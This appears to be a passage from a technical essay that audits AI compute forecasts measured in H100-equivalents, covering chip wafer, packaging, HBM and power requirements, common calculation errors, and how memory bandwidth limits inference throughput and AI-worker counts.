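Prices may also change without any change in the hardware. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, and Epoch AI expects these buyers to pay more than Google does. When those sales enter the data, the average TPU price per H100e could rise.

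A scenario that starts from a budget should therefore specify the chips before converting dollars into anything else. At the prices in the table, $100 billion would buy about 2.7 million B200s, worth 6.8 million H100e, or 8.3 million Ironwoods, worth 19 million H100e. The B200s would need about 520 million GB of memory and the Ironwoods 1.6 billion GB. At $15 per gigabyte, the Ironwoods' memory would cost $24 billion, more than two thirds of total HBM sales in 2025.

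## One tenfold rise audited five ways

Suppose a scenario starts with one million H100s and ends with 10 million H100e. The million H100s hold 80 petabytes (80 million gigabytes) of HBM. Making them took about 28,600 logic wafers and 34,400 CoWoS wafers, using the H100 yields and loads from the wafer calculations above. The chips that make up the 10 million H100e are unspecified. They could be more H100s, Rubins rated at 8 bits, Rubins rated at their sparse 4-bit speed, Google's TPU v7s or Amazon's Trainium2s.

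For simplicity, each final fleet below contains only one kind of chip. An owner who kept the original H100s would need 9 million H100e of new chips, which would cut every production figure by a tenth.

### What each chip supplies and needs

| Chip and rate | H100e per chip | HBM per chip, GB | Working chips per logic wafer | Working chips per CoWoS wafer | Packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
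| H100 | 1.00 | 80 | 34.9 | 29.1 | 97% |
| Rubin, dense 8-bit | 8.84 | 288 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 90% |
| Rubin, sparse 4-bit | 25.3 | 288 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 90% |
| TPU v7 | 2.33 | 192 | 13.7 | 15.5 | 97% |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 96 | 49 | 26.7 | 97% |

The H100 and Rubin rows use the same yields and package sizes as before. For Rubin, 56 dies fit on a wafer, 60% of them work, 90% survive packaging and each chip needs two. That gives 56 × 0.60 × 0.90 ÷ 2 = 15.1 chips per wafer.

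Google (2025) lists the TPU v7 at 4,614 trillion FP8 operations per second, which is 2.33 H100e. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the same set of the phone makers' wafers could make either 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million TPU v7s, which works out to 13.7 TPUs per logic wafer. The usual formula gives a roughly similar 16.3 for two dies of the largest printable size. The table's packaging figure is based on an assumed 16 TPUs per CoWoS wafer, as with Blackwell, since both chips have two computing dies and eight memory stacks.

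Trainium2's packaging figure is the one inferred from Amazon's share of CoWoS capacity. Its logic figure is the weakest in the table. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025 and that NVIDIA alone used 7.4%, which leaves about 100,000 wafers for AMD, Google and Amazon. Those three used about 181,000 CoWoS wafers, or about 0.55 logic wafers per CoWoS wafer. Applying that ratio to Trainium2 gives 49 chips per logic wafer, which could easily be wrong by a third.

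The 96 GB memory figure is better supported. The *GPU & Accelerator Comparator* from gentic.news lists 0.192 GB per watt, which also comes to 96 GB at the 500 watts in Epoch AI's January 2026 table.

### Five fleets of 10 million H100e

Dividing 10 million by each chip's H100e gives the number of chips, and the loads above then give what each fleet needs.

| Fleet | Chips | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM in the fleet |
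|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 M ÷ 1.00 = 10 M | 10 M ÷ 34.9 ≈ 290,000 | 10 M ÷ 29.1 ≈ 340,000 | 10 M × 80 GB = 800 PB |
| Rubin, dense 8-bit | 10 M ÷ 8.84 = 1.13 M | 1.13 M ÷ 15.1 ≈ 75,000 | 1.13 M ÷ 11.7 ≈ 97,000 | 1.13 M × 288 GB ≈ 326 PB |
| Rubin, sparse 4-bit | 10 M ÷ 25.3 = 0.396 M | 0.396 M ÷ 15.1 ≈ 26,000 | 0.396 M ÷ 11.7 ≈ 34,000 | 0.396 M × 288 GB ≈ 114 PB |
| TPU v7 | 10 M ÷ 2.33 = 4.29 M | 4.29 M ÷ 13.7 ≈ 310,000 | 4.29 M ÷ 15.5 ≈ 280,000 | 4.29 M × 192 GB ≈ 824 PB |
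| Trainium2 | 10 M ÷ 0.66 = 15.15 M | 15.15 M ÷ 49 ≈ 310,000 | 15.15 M ÷ 26.7 ≈ 570,000 | 15.15 M × 96 GB ≈ 1,450 PB |

Rubin's logic figure covers only its two computing dies. Chiam and colleagues' estimate of about 6.4 Rubins per wafer, which probably includes other 3-nanometre parts, would raise the figure from 75,000 to about 177,000.

The next table shows each result as a multiple of the figure for the original million H100s, along with the power that a data centre would need for each fleet. For most of the chips, the power per chip is the rating in Epoch AI's table (700 watts for the H100, 960 for the TPU v7 and 500 for Trainium2), doubled to cover servers, networks and cooling. For Rubin it is 2.5 kilowatts, since NVIDIA puts 40,000 of them in a 100-megawatt site.

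| Fleet | Chips | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million H100s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 GW |
| H100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 GW |
| Rubin, dense 8-bit | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 GW |
| Rubin, sparse 4-bit | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 GW |
| TPU v7 | 4.3 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8.2 GW |
| Trainium2 | 15 | 11 | 17 | 18 | 15 GW |

Only the H100 fleet grows by the same multiple in every column. With Rubin, 13% more chips supply ten times the computing power but only four times the memory. The TPU v7 fleet has fewer than half as many chips as the H100 fleet but slightly more memory, because TPU v7 has 82 GB per H100e and an H100 has 80 GB.

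Recent sales suggest how long each fleet would take to build. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, so a fleet of 10 million H100s is more than twice that total. Epoch AI estimates Amazon's 2025 volume at about 1.1 million Trainium2s, so 15 million would take about 14 years at that rate.

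That last figure depends heavily on which version of the data the auditor uses. Epoch AI's January 2026 table shows Amazon acquiring 575,000 Trainium2s in the third quarter of 2025, while its later methodology gives 290,000. At the older rate, acquiring the same fleet would take less than seven years.

Google's fleet looks closer. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, and at that pace the tenfold rise would take five quarters. The 1.13 million Rubins are only about 15% of the GPUs that UBS expects NVIDIA to make in 2026.

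### What the sparse rating changes

Rating Rubin at its sparse 4-bit speed raises its H100e count but adds no computing power. At that rating, 396,000 Rubins count as 10 million H100e, but they are worth only 3.5 million at dense 8-bit rates. The same change in rating would raise the count for the 1.13 million Rubins to 28.6 million H100e.

In the table's sparse-rating row, the scenario appears to raise computing power tenfold while using fewer logic wafers, about the same packaging and less electricity than the original million H100s. NVIDIA's chips improved greatly between the H100 and Rubin, but the dense 8-bit row already includes that improvement.

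### The fleets against 2025 supply

To express these loads as shares of world supply, the auditor needs each supply figure in the same unit. Epoch AI's estimates give about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers and 660,000 CoWoS wafers for 2025. HBM supply is available only in dollars, at about $35 billion. Epoch AI prices the B200's memory at around $15 per gigabyte, and at that price the market comes to about 2,330 petabytes:

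$35 billion ÷ $15 per GB ≈ 2.33 billion GB

At $14 and $17, the ends of Epoch AI's price range, the total would be 2,500 and 2,060 petabytes. Some memory sold in 2025 was of older, cheaper types, so the true total could be higher still.

The memory column below includes the memory lost in failed packages, because suppliers had to make that too.

| Fleet | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM used, PB | Share of 2025 HBM |
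|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7% | 52% | 825 | 35% |
| Rubin, dense 8-bit | 2% | 15% | 362 | 16% |
| Rubin, sparse 4-bit | 0.7% | 5% | 127 | 5% |
| TPU v7 | 8% | 42% | 849 | 36% |
| Trainium2 | 8% | 86% | 1,500 | 64% |

The chips could still have been hard to make even if they needed only a small share of total supply. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87% of CoWoS capacity and 90% of HBM in 2025, which left about 86,000 CoWoS wafers and 230 petabytes of HBM for everyone else. Even the 1.13 million Rubins would have needed more than that, at 97,000 wafers and 362 petabytes, so building them would have meant making fewer of the four companies' other chips. A scenario's author could switch to the sparse rating without noticing, and the fleet would then appear to fit because it would need only 34,000 wafers and 127 petabytes.

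The logic shares look small because they combine two process families. TPU v7 and Rubin both need 3-nanometre wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that the world made 1.42 million of these in 2025. The TPU fleet would use 22% of them. The Rubin fleet would use 5%, or 12% if the count includes the other parts in Rubin systems. TrendForce estimates that AI actually used 5% of 3-nanometre capacity in 2025.

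The memory shares also combine parts that aren't interchangeable. IFP points out that the H200, B200 and TPU v7 all use the same eight-layer HBM3E stacks, so a stack used in one is unavailable to the others. Rubin uses HBM4, and suppliers made little of it in 2025, so its 16% compares size only and doesn't imply that anyone could have built the fleet that year. HBM3E and HBM4 still compete for production capacity, since SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both on the same process.

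The choice of supply estimate matters most for the Trainium2 fleet. Epoch AI's analysis with the earlier supply window gives 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. With that many wafers, the fleet's packaging share would rise from 86% to between 91% and 98%.

DIGITIMES uses a broader definition that includes "CoWoS-like" packaging, and forecasts 1.313 million wafers for 2026, 48% more than in 2025. That implies about 887,000 wafers in 2025, which lowers the share to 64%. An auditor who reports a share should therefore state which supply estimate it uses.

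### A mixed fleet

Any real fleet will contain more than one kind of chip. In Epoch AI's January table, NVIDIA supplied about 61% of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025, Google about 20% and Amazon about 10%. AMD and Huawei supplied the rest.

A simplified version of that mix keeps the original million H100s and adds 9 million H100e of new chips, of which 5 million come from Rubins, 3 million from TPU v7s and 1 million from Trainium2s. NVIDIA then has 60% of the final stock, Google 30% and Amazon 10%. Including packaging losses, a million H100e needs about 36 petabytes of HBM in Rubins, 85 in TPU v7s and 150 in Trainium2s, so the new chips need:

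5 × 36.2 + 3 × 84.9 + 1 × 150 ≈ 586 petabytes

The same calculation for packaging gives about 188,000 CoWoS wafers. Amazon's chips supply a tenth of the final computing power, but they account for 45% of the new packages, 30% of the new packaging wafers and a quarter of the new memory.

Nobody can know the mix or the yields years in advance, so an audit of a forecast should produce a range. The table below varies Rubin's contribution from 7 million H100e down to 3 million and splits the rest between Google and Amazon three to one. Each cell gives the result at the yields used so far, with results for the best and worst yields in brackets.

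| Needed for 9 million new H100e | 7 M Rubin, 1.5 M TPU, 0.5 M Trainium2 | 5 M Rubin, 3 M TPU, 1 M Trainium2 | 3 M Rubin, 4.5 M TPU, 1.5 M Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 2.2 million | 3.4 million | 4.5 million |
| Logic wafers | 115,000 (103,000–188,000) | 162,000 (151,000–218,000) | 210,000 (199,000–248,000) |
| CoWoS wafers | 138,000 (129,000–169,000) | 188,000 (176,000–217,000) | 239,000 (223,000–265,000) |
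| HBM, PB | 456 (438–557) | 586 (568–664) | 716 (698–770) |

For Rubin, the best case assumes yields of 70% for dies and 95% for packaging. The worst case for packaging is a 65% yield, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200. The worst case for logic is Chiam and colleagues' figure of 6.4 Rubins per wafer, which implies more wafers per Rubin than even a 40% die yield would. TPU packaging yields range from 95% to 99%, and Trainium2's packaging load varies with Amazon's inferred share of CoWoS, which ranges from 6% to 8%.

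The chip mix affects memory and packaging needs more than the yields do. Going from the Rubin-heavy fleet to the one with more custom chips raises the memory needed by 57% and the packaging by about 73%. Within the middle fleet, going from the best yields to the worst raises memory by only 17% and packaging by 23%.

The worst yields are also the least likely. Epoch AI reports that a change to one mask fixed Blackwell's early packaging problems by late 2024. An auditor with limited time should use it to find out which chips a scenario assumes.

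Across the table, the new chips would take 3% to 6% of 2025's advanced logic wafers, 20% to 40% of CoWoS wafers and 19% to 33% of HBM. That demand would be spread over however many years the tenfold rise takes.

### A faulty audit of the same scenario

Suppose the stock rises from 1 million to 10 million H100e over three years at a steady rate, about 2.15-fold a year. It reaches 4.6 million after two years, so the third year adds 5.4 million. If every chip made that year is a Rubin, the auditor should get about 606,000 packages and 194 petabytes of HBM.

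| Audit of the third year | Rubins | CoWoS wafers | HBM used, PB | Share of 2025 HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 million | 52,000 | 194 | 8% |
| Takes the whole stock for one year's output | 1.13 million | 97,000 | 362 | 16% |
| Takes each H100e for one Rubin | 5.4 million | 458,000 | 1,715 | 73% |
| Makes both mistakes | 10 million | 855,000 | 3,200 | 137% |
| Uses Rubin's sparse 4-bit rate | 0.21 million | 18,000 | 68 | 3% |

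Multiplying H100e by Rubin's 288 GB overstates memory 8.8-fold. The mistake is easy to make because both numbers are correct and the product is in gigabytes. Confusing the stock with the year's output multiplies the error by another 1.9. Together, the two mistakes turn a need for 8% of 2025's HBM supply into a need for more than all of it, and the auditor would wrongly call the scenario impossible. Using the sparse rate has the opposite effect, making the requirement look almost three times too small.

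Memory per chip shows whether a scenario has confused H100e with packages. Each Rubin is 8.84 H100e, so 5.4 million H100e is 606,000 Rubins. Dividing 1,715 petabytes among them gives about 2,800 GB per chip, but NVIDIA lists 288 GB. An auditor who doesn't know which chips the scenario assumes can check memory per H100e instead. The mistaken figure is 288 GB per H100e before packaging losses, compared with 145 GB for Trainium2, the most memory-heavy chip in these comparisons.

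Calculating chips per wafer is another way to catch the same confusion. If a document gives the correct number of CoWoS wafers, 52,000, but describes the 5.4 million H100e as "5.4 million chips", the division gives more than 100 chips per wafer. A CoWoS wafer has room for only about 30 H100s, and for even fewer Rubin chips, because Rubin's package is roughly twice the size.

Power per chip is the easiest check when a scenario gives gigawatts. The fleet of 1.13 million Rubins needs 2.8 gigawatts. Dividing that by 10 million "chips" gives 280 watts each, including the chip's share of the building's power use. An H100 needs about 1,400 watts on that basis and a Rubin 2,500, so the 280 watts must be per H100e. The same check can show whether a scenario used the sparse rating, which lowers Rubin's power to about 99 watts per H100e.

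None of these ratios would reveal that a stock had been mistaken for a year's output. Using the year-end stock of 10 million H100e as the year's output, instead of 5.4 million, raises the chips, wafers, memory and power by the same factor, so every ratio stays normal. The stock identity does reveal the error, because if 4.6 million H100e existed at the start of the year and factories made 10 million more, the year would end with 14.6 million, not 10 million. A list of annual stocks is enough to run this test, but a final total alone is not.

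### The same test on AI 2027

Dean's forecast also rises tenfold, on a larger scale, from 10 million H100e to 100 million, with 60 million made in 2027. At Rubin's real 8-bit rate, 60 million H100e is 6.8 million packages, which need about 580,000 CoWoS wafers and 2,170 petabytes of HBM. IFP reports that NVIDIA had already booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, so the forecast needs fewer wafers for 2027 than one company could buy a year earlier.

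For memory, 2026 demand is a better yardstick than 2025 supply. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in consumer electronics shipments would free 27,690 million gigabits of memory, nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. That puts demand at about 35,000 million gigabits, or 4,300 petabytes at eight bits to the byte. Reading gigabits as gigabytes would overstate demand eightfold. The 6.8 million Rubins would need half of the 4,300 petabytes.

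An auditor who made both mistakes would multiply 100 million H100e by 288 GB, allow for packaging losses, and get 32,000 petabytes, more than seven times the 2026 demand. This would make AI 2027 look absurd even though every input to the calculation is correct.

Even with the correct calculation, whether the forecast is feasible depends on which chips supply the compute. If TPU v7s supplied all 60 million H100e, they would need about 5,100 petabytes of memory, 18% more than total demand in 2026. Trainium2s would need 9,000 petabytes. Rubins would need about 3,200 if each were worth only the 6 H100e that Dean expected.

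The result for logic wafers is also conditional. Dean argued that AI chips shouldn't need more than about 40% of TSMC's advanced capacity by 2027, even if nobody built more. The 6.8 million Rubins would take 450,000 to 1.06 million wafers, which fits that limit at 12% to 28% of the advanced wafers made in 2025. But they would all come from 3-nanometre lines, and would take 32% to 75% of that year's 3-nanometre supply. Dean's argument holds for advanced wafers as a whole but is much weaker for the 3-nanometre wafers that Rubin uses.

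### A worksheet for the audit

In the five fleets above, 10 million H100e could have anywhere from 326 to 1,450 petabytes of memory, depending on which chips make up the fleet. If the number format is also unknown, the bottom of that range falls to 114 petabytes. Confusing stock with output causes an error of about a factor of two when the stock grows this fast, and a larger error when it grows slowly. Poor information about yields causes a much smaller error.

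Reports can also use different rates for the same chip. IFP's 2026 report uses 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the B200, while its 2025 work used 5,000, so a B200 counts as either 2.3 or 2.5 H100e. The auditor should record the rate as well as the chip's name.

| Step | Calculation | What the scenario must state | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the figure | Stock at year end = stock at the start + output − retirements | Stock or output, the dates, the makers included and the assumed chip life | Annual stocks and output don't add up |
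| 2. Rate each chip | H100e per chip = dense 8-bit rate ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second | Chip models and versions, number format, dense or sparse rate | The ratio is very different by TPP or at 16 bits |
| 3. Count packages | Packages = H100e from each model ÷ H100e per package | Each model's share of the total, and whether it counts chips, dies or H100e | More H100e per package than any listed chip supplies |
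| 4. Split the growth | Share of a factor = log(factor) ÷ log(total growth) | The starting fleet, in the same unit and format | The factors don't multiply to the total growth |
| 5. Find the logic wafers | Packages × dies per package ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield) | Die area, number of dies and TSMC process | More working dies than fit on a wafer |
| 6. Find the CoWoS wafers | Packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield) | Package size or interposer type | More than about 30 chips the size of an H100 per wafer |
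| 7. Find the memory | Packages × gigabytes per package ÷ packaging yield | Gigabytes per chip and HBM generation | Much more than 150 GB per H100e |
| 8. Check the power | Packages × watts per package, including the site | Gigawatts, and whether they cover chips or whole sites | A few hundred watts per "chip" |
| 9. Compare with supply | Input needed ÷ world supply of that input in the same period | The year in which factories make the chips | A share above 100%, or supply in dollars beside a need in gigabytes |

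## What peak operations per second leave out

A count in H100e adds up peak arithmetic rates, but chips rarely run at their peak. *Transformative AI and Compute* listed this among the weaknesses of datasheet FLOP/s before the H100e unit existed. The problem matters most for generating text, where a chip often spends more time reading its memory than calculating.

### Why reading memory slows text generation

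A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once and stores intermediate results for each, called the KV cache. In decoding, it writes the reply one token at a time, and for every new token the chip must read the model's parameters and the KV cache from HBM again.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models each stage with a simple rule, which works because a chip can calculate and load data at the same time:

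time = the longer of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

One example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a Blackwell rack of 72 packages. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB. The rack reads memory at 576 terabytes per second, so it can read the whole model in about 0.87 ms. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, processing the prompts (prefill) takes about 100 ms of arithmetic but only one pass through the parameters, so arithmetic limits the speed. Generating the replies (decoding) takes 1,000 passes, one for each token a user receives. Those passes take about 870 ms and the arithmetic only 30 to 50 ms, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

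### Two chips worth one H100e each

The H100 and the H200 have the same peak rate, but the H200 reads memory at 4.8 terabytes per second and the H100 at 3.35. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits takes up 70 GB. With a single user, the chip reads all 70 GB for each token, so the H100 generates 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens per second and the H200 generates 69. An H100 could do the operations for each token, about 140 billion, in 0.07 ms, but it takes 21 ms to read the parameters.

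Operators get more out of a chip by serving many users at once, because one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. Every user also needs a KV cache, though, and the chip has to hold and read all of those. If each cache takes 1 GB, the number of users depends on how much memory the model leaves free:

tokens per second = users × bandwidth ÷ (model size + users × cache per user)

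| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| H100e | 1 | 1 |
| One user, tokens per second | 48 | 69 |
| Users that fit in memory | 10 | 71 |
| All users together, tokens per second | 420 | 2,400 |
| Share of the peak 8-bit rate in use | 3% | 17% |

The nearly sixfold gap in total output is an extreme case, because this model barely fits on one H100. Splitting the model across two H100s leaves room for 90 users and produces about 1,900 tokens per second per chip, which cuts the H200's advantage to 28% (ignoring the time the chips spend exchanging data).

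### Putting idle arithmetic units to work

Serving software can put much of the idle arithmetic capacity to use. With chunked prefill, the chip works on the next prompts while it waits for memory during decoding. In Epoch AI's example, a batch then takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic, at 1.5 ms per user, and its memory reads, at 869 ms plus 0.5 ms per user. Memory is the limit up to about 870 users per rack, and arithmetic is beyond that. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users.

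Speculative decoding has a similar effect. A small model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, so the main model reads its parameters fewer times. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about threefold for decoding and 1.6-fold to twofold overall.

To allow for real conditions, Epoch AI fitted its throughput model to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. The chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure also reflects delays in moving data between chips. For 8,000-token prompts, this correction lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The new estimate is about 63% of the old one, close to the 65% for arithmetic, so arithmetic was evidently still the main limit.

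So the claim that bandwidth limits inference is too strong. But the H100e count is still a poor guide to how much text a stock can produce. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Blackwell packages sold by the end of 2025 in these racks, or about 8.5 million H100e, could generate 20 billion tokens per second from 8,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, which are closer to what a coding agent handles, the same chips could generate 500 million tokens per second, a fortieth as many.

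### Growth in agent capacity and in bandwidth

The most direct evidence against H100e as a measure of inference is Li's estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, November 2026). Li combined Epoch AI's chip sales data with an index that rates each chip for inference and takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026).

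Dividing the growth in agent capacity by the growth in H100e shows that agent capacity per H100e rose about 1.8-fold in a year. A scenario that scaled its number of agents in proportion to H100e would have underestimated the number at the end of that year by 43%. The 4.6-fold growth is in modelled capacity for one type of work, so it shouldn't replace the growth rate of compute in general.

Agents strain memory more than chatbots do. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from real coding-agent traffic, which has long contexts, many turns and heavy reuse of earlier text. A server can skip most of the prefill arithmetic by keeping the KV cache from the previous turn, but the cache takes up memory. Large models also have to run across many chips. An H100 server links only eight at full speed, while a Blackwell rack links 72. NVIDIA reports that its newer Blackwell rack runs up to 20 times as many agents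 per megawatt as an H200 server. That is a vendor's best case, but it far exceeds the 1.5-fold gain in peak operations per watt that Dean estimated between the two generations.

Memory bandwidth can also be added up across the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total HBM bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1-fold a year. It multiplied each quarter's shipments by each chip's bandwidth. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI modelled the H200's share as an S-shaped curve and weighted the possible curves by how well they matched six public data points, such as press reports on deliveries. Testing different chip variants gave a range of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, with annual growth of 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold. The total has the same gaps as the chip sales data behind it.

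Epoch AI put the growth of computing power at 3.4-fold a year when it cited 4.1-fold for memory bandwidth. Bandwidth per unit of compute was therefore rising about 1.2-fold a year, much less than the 1.8-fold rise in agent capacity per H100e. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods and the index counts more than bandwidth. For the stock as a whole, measuring by bandwidth instead of compute makes little difference. Dividing 70 million TB/s by the H100's 3.35 TB/s gives the bandwidth of 21 million H100s, close to the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted by the end of 2025.

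Over the longer record, however, the bandwidth of individual chips grew more slowly than their operations per second, doubling every 4.1 years rather than every 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Engineers call this the memory wall. If that pattern returned, H100e would start to overstate growth in serving capacity, so a scenario shouldn't extend the 1.8-fold gap into the 2030s.

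### The same chip at 4 and 8 bits

A B200's peak operations per second are twice as high at 4 bits as at 8. SemiAnalysis' *B200* compares the two formats on one model, GLM 5/5.1, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token replies. It holds the speed of each user's reply fixed, because throughput depends on that speed.

| Speed for each user, tokens/s | 4-bit throughput per chip, tokens/s | 8-bit throughput per chip, tokens/s | Ratio |
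|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 2,935 | 1,381 | 2.1 |
| 78 | 1,980 | 906 | 2.2 |
| 110 | 1,417 | 569 | 2.5 |

The gain is larger than you would expect from peak rates and grows as users demand faster replies. NVIDIA measured a much smaller gain of 20% in training.

The runs differed in more than number format. SemiAnalysis uses the best available software configuration for each format, which may include speculative decoding for only one of them. It also interpolates between measured points. It reports accuracy separately, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy the faster format loses.

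The runs also seem to have used different numbers of chips. At each speed, SemiAnalysis lists almost the same number of simultaneous users for both formats, such as 29 and 28 at the lowest speed. Total output was therefore almost the same, so the 8-bit runs must have spread it over about twice as many chips, probably because the model takes up twice the memory at 8 bits.

This makes the twofold part of the gain hard to interpret. Going to 4 bits doubles the peak arithmetic rate, and it also halves the space the parameters take up and the data the chip reads for each token. The gain would therefore be about twofold whether the limit was arithmetic, memory capacity or memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Precision Comparisons* lists 46 such pairings of chip, model and format, so a single model on a B200 isn't enough to show how large the gain usually is.

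Comparing the B200 with the B300 is a better way to separate the two explanations. Both chips read memory at the same speed, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the B200 and 13,500 trillion for the B300. If arithmetic were the limit, the B300 should be up to 50% faster. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* shows that it was 2% faster on one model and 6% faster on Qwen3.5 397B in 4-bit runs from the summer of 2026.

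The software differed in the Qwen run too, with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM on the B200 and the open-source SGLang on the B300. SemiAnalysis warns that it compares complete serving systems rather than chips alone. These results also seem to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that arithmetic limits short prompts. The reason might be less mature software for the B300, or slower communication in ordinary servers than in racks. Even so, rating both chips at 2.5 H100e by their 8-bit speed came closer to these measurements than TPP did, since TPP rates the B300 50% higher than the B200.

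### Utilisation

Low utilisation is often caused by a memory limit. In the example above, the H100 ran at 3% of its peak rate because it spent most of its time reading from memory.

Dean's 40% applies to the headline training totals, and the forecast uses lower values elsewhere:

| Work | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Training runs, headline totals | 40% |
| Pre-training in 2024 | 35% |
| A company's whole compute budget | 30% |
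| Post-training in 2024 | 20% |
| Serving customers in 2024 | about 10% |

Post-training is the later stage of training that teaches a model to reason or follow instructions, often by having it generate many attempts. A million H100e running for a year perform about 1.2 × 10^28 16-bit FLOP at 40% of peak and 3 × 10^27 at 10%.

The choice of utilisation rate affects the forecast's last training run, for a model called Agent-4. Dean gives the company 18% of a world stock of 80 million H100e and puts 20% of that share, or 2.9 million H100e, into training. Over four months at 40% utilisation, these chips perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, which matches the forecast's "+1e28". But by then 95% of training compute goes to post-training, which Dean estimated in 2024 to run at 20% utilisation. At that rate the run comes to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Better software could raise utilisation by 2027, but Dean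 would need to state that assumption.

### Counting AI workers in AI 2027

To count AI researchers, Dean switches to memory bandwidth and assumes a purpose-built inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

The calculation starts with a model of 10 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, which takes 5 terabytes. Dean reserves another 1.8 terabytes, leaving 11 for KV caches. A copy of the model with 20,000 tokens of context needs a 25-gigabyte cache, so each chip holds 440 copies. At every step the chip reads the parameters and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total. At 720 terabytes per second, it completes 45 steps per second, so each copy generates 45 tokens per second.

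A thousand of these chips, or 100,000 H100e, could therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, for a total of about 20 million tokens per second. The same chips could instead spread each instance of the model over 10 chips and serve only 10 copies from it. That gives 1,000 copies at about 1,350 tokens per second, for a total of about 1.35 million.

The number of AI workers therefore means little unless the scenario also gives their speed. Claims should be compared by the product of the two, and in Dean's forecast the products disagree. The table for late 2027 has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or about 260 million tokens per second in total. The summary has about a million copies at 500 words per second, which is at least 500 million tokens per second.

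Several assumptions that don't appear in H100e can change the number of workers by a large factor:

- **Context length.** With 128,000 tokens of context per copy instead of 20,000, each cache takes 160 GB and a chip holds about 69 copies instead of 440.
- **Memory per chip.** A footnote gives the chip 360 memory stacks of 24 GB each, which is only 8.6 terabytes. That would leave room for about 74 copies. The 17.8 terabytes in the table is more plausible, because Dean's projected Rubin Ultra has 64 GB in a 16-layer stack, and at that density a 12-layer stack holds 48 GB.
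- **Type of chip.** In purpose-built chips, the 1 million H100e for this work in late 2027 come with 7.2 million terabytes per second of bandwidth. In B200s they would come with 3.2 million, so the company would get fewer than half as many tokens from an equal H100e count.

Dean also assumes that the chips reach their full peak bandwidth, although the forecast discounts peak FLOP/s for training. If they reached only the 30% of peak that Epoch AI measured, output would fall by more than two thirds. Speculative decoding, which the calculation also leaves out, could roughly make up for that. The figures for these two effects don't come from a chip like Dean's, so the effects may not cancel out.

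### The case for keeping H100e

Epoch AI calls operations per second "the single most useful metric" because AI chips are made to perform operations. It also describes H100e as an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. Dean considers processing performance most relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference.

There are good reasons to measure compute by peak operations per second. Peak rates are published for most chips and don't change with software updates. Chip designers also tend to increase memory bandwidth along with arithmetic speed. A B200 has 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each H100e, close to the H100's 3.35. Chunked prefill and speculative decoding also make arithmetic speed matter more in inference than the simplest calculations suggest.

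The reply is weaker for a fleet that mostly generates text. In Dean's allocation for late 2027, 45% of the leading company's compute goes to generating synthetic data, automating research, serving customers and monitoring. Some of the post-training and research experiments would also consist of generating text. Epoch AI evidently sees the problem too, since it later built the inference index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) introduced the index in *The Epoch Brief*, where they wrote that gains in inference can be much larger than gains in FLOP/s.

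### Bandwidth, throughput or two figures

Replacing H100e with bandwidth would fix one error and introduce others. Training and prefill depend mostly on arithmetic, and bandwidth doesn't measure how much a chip can hold. Dean rates a wafer-sized Cerebras chip at 5,800 H100s by bandwidth, but it has only 44 GB of memory, so on its own it can serve models of up to about 40 billion parameters. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the ratios of computation to bandwidth and to memory capacity vary substantially between agent workloads, so no fixed weighting of the three suits them all.

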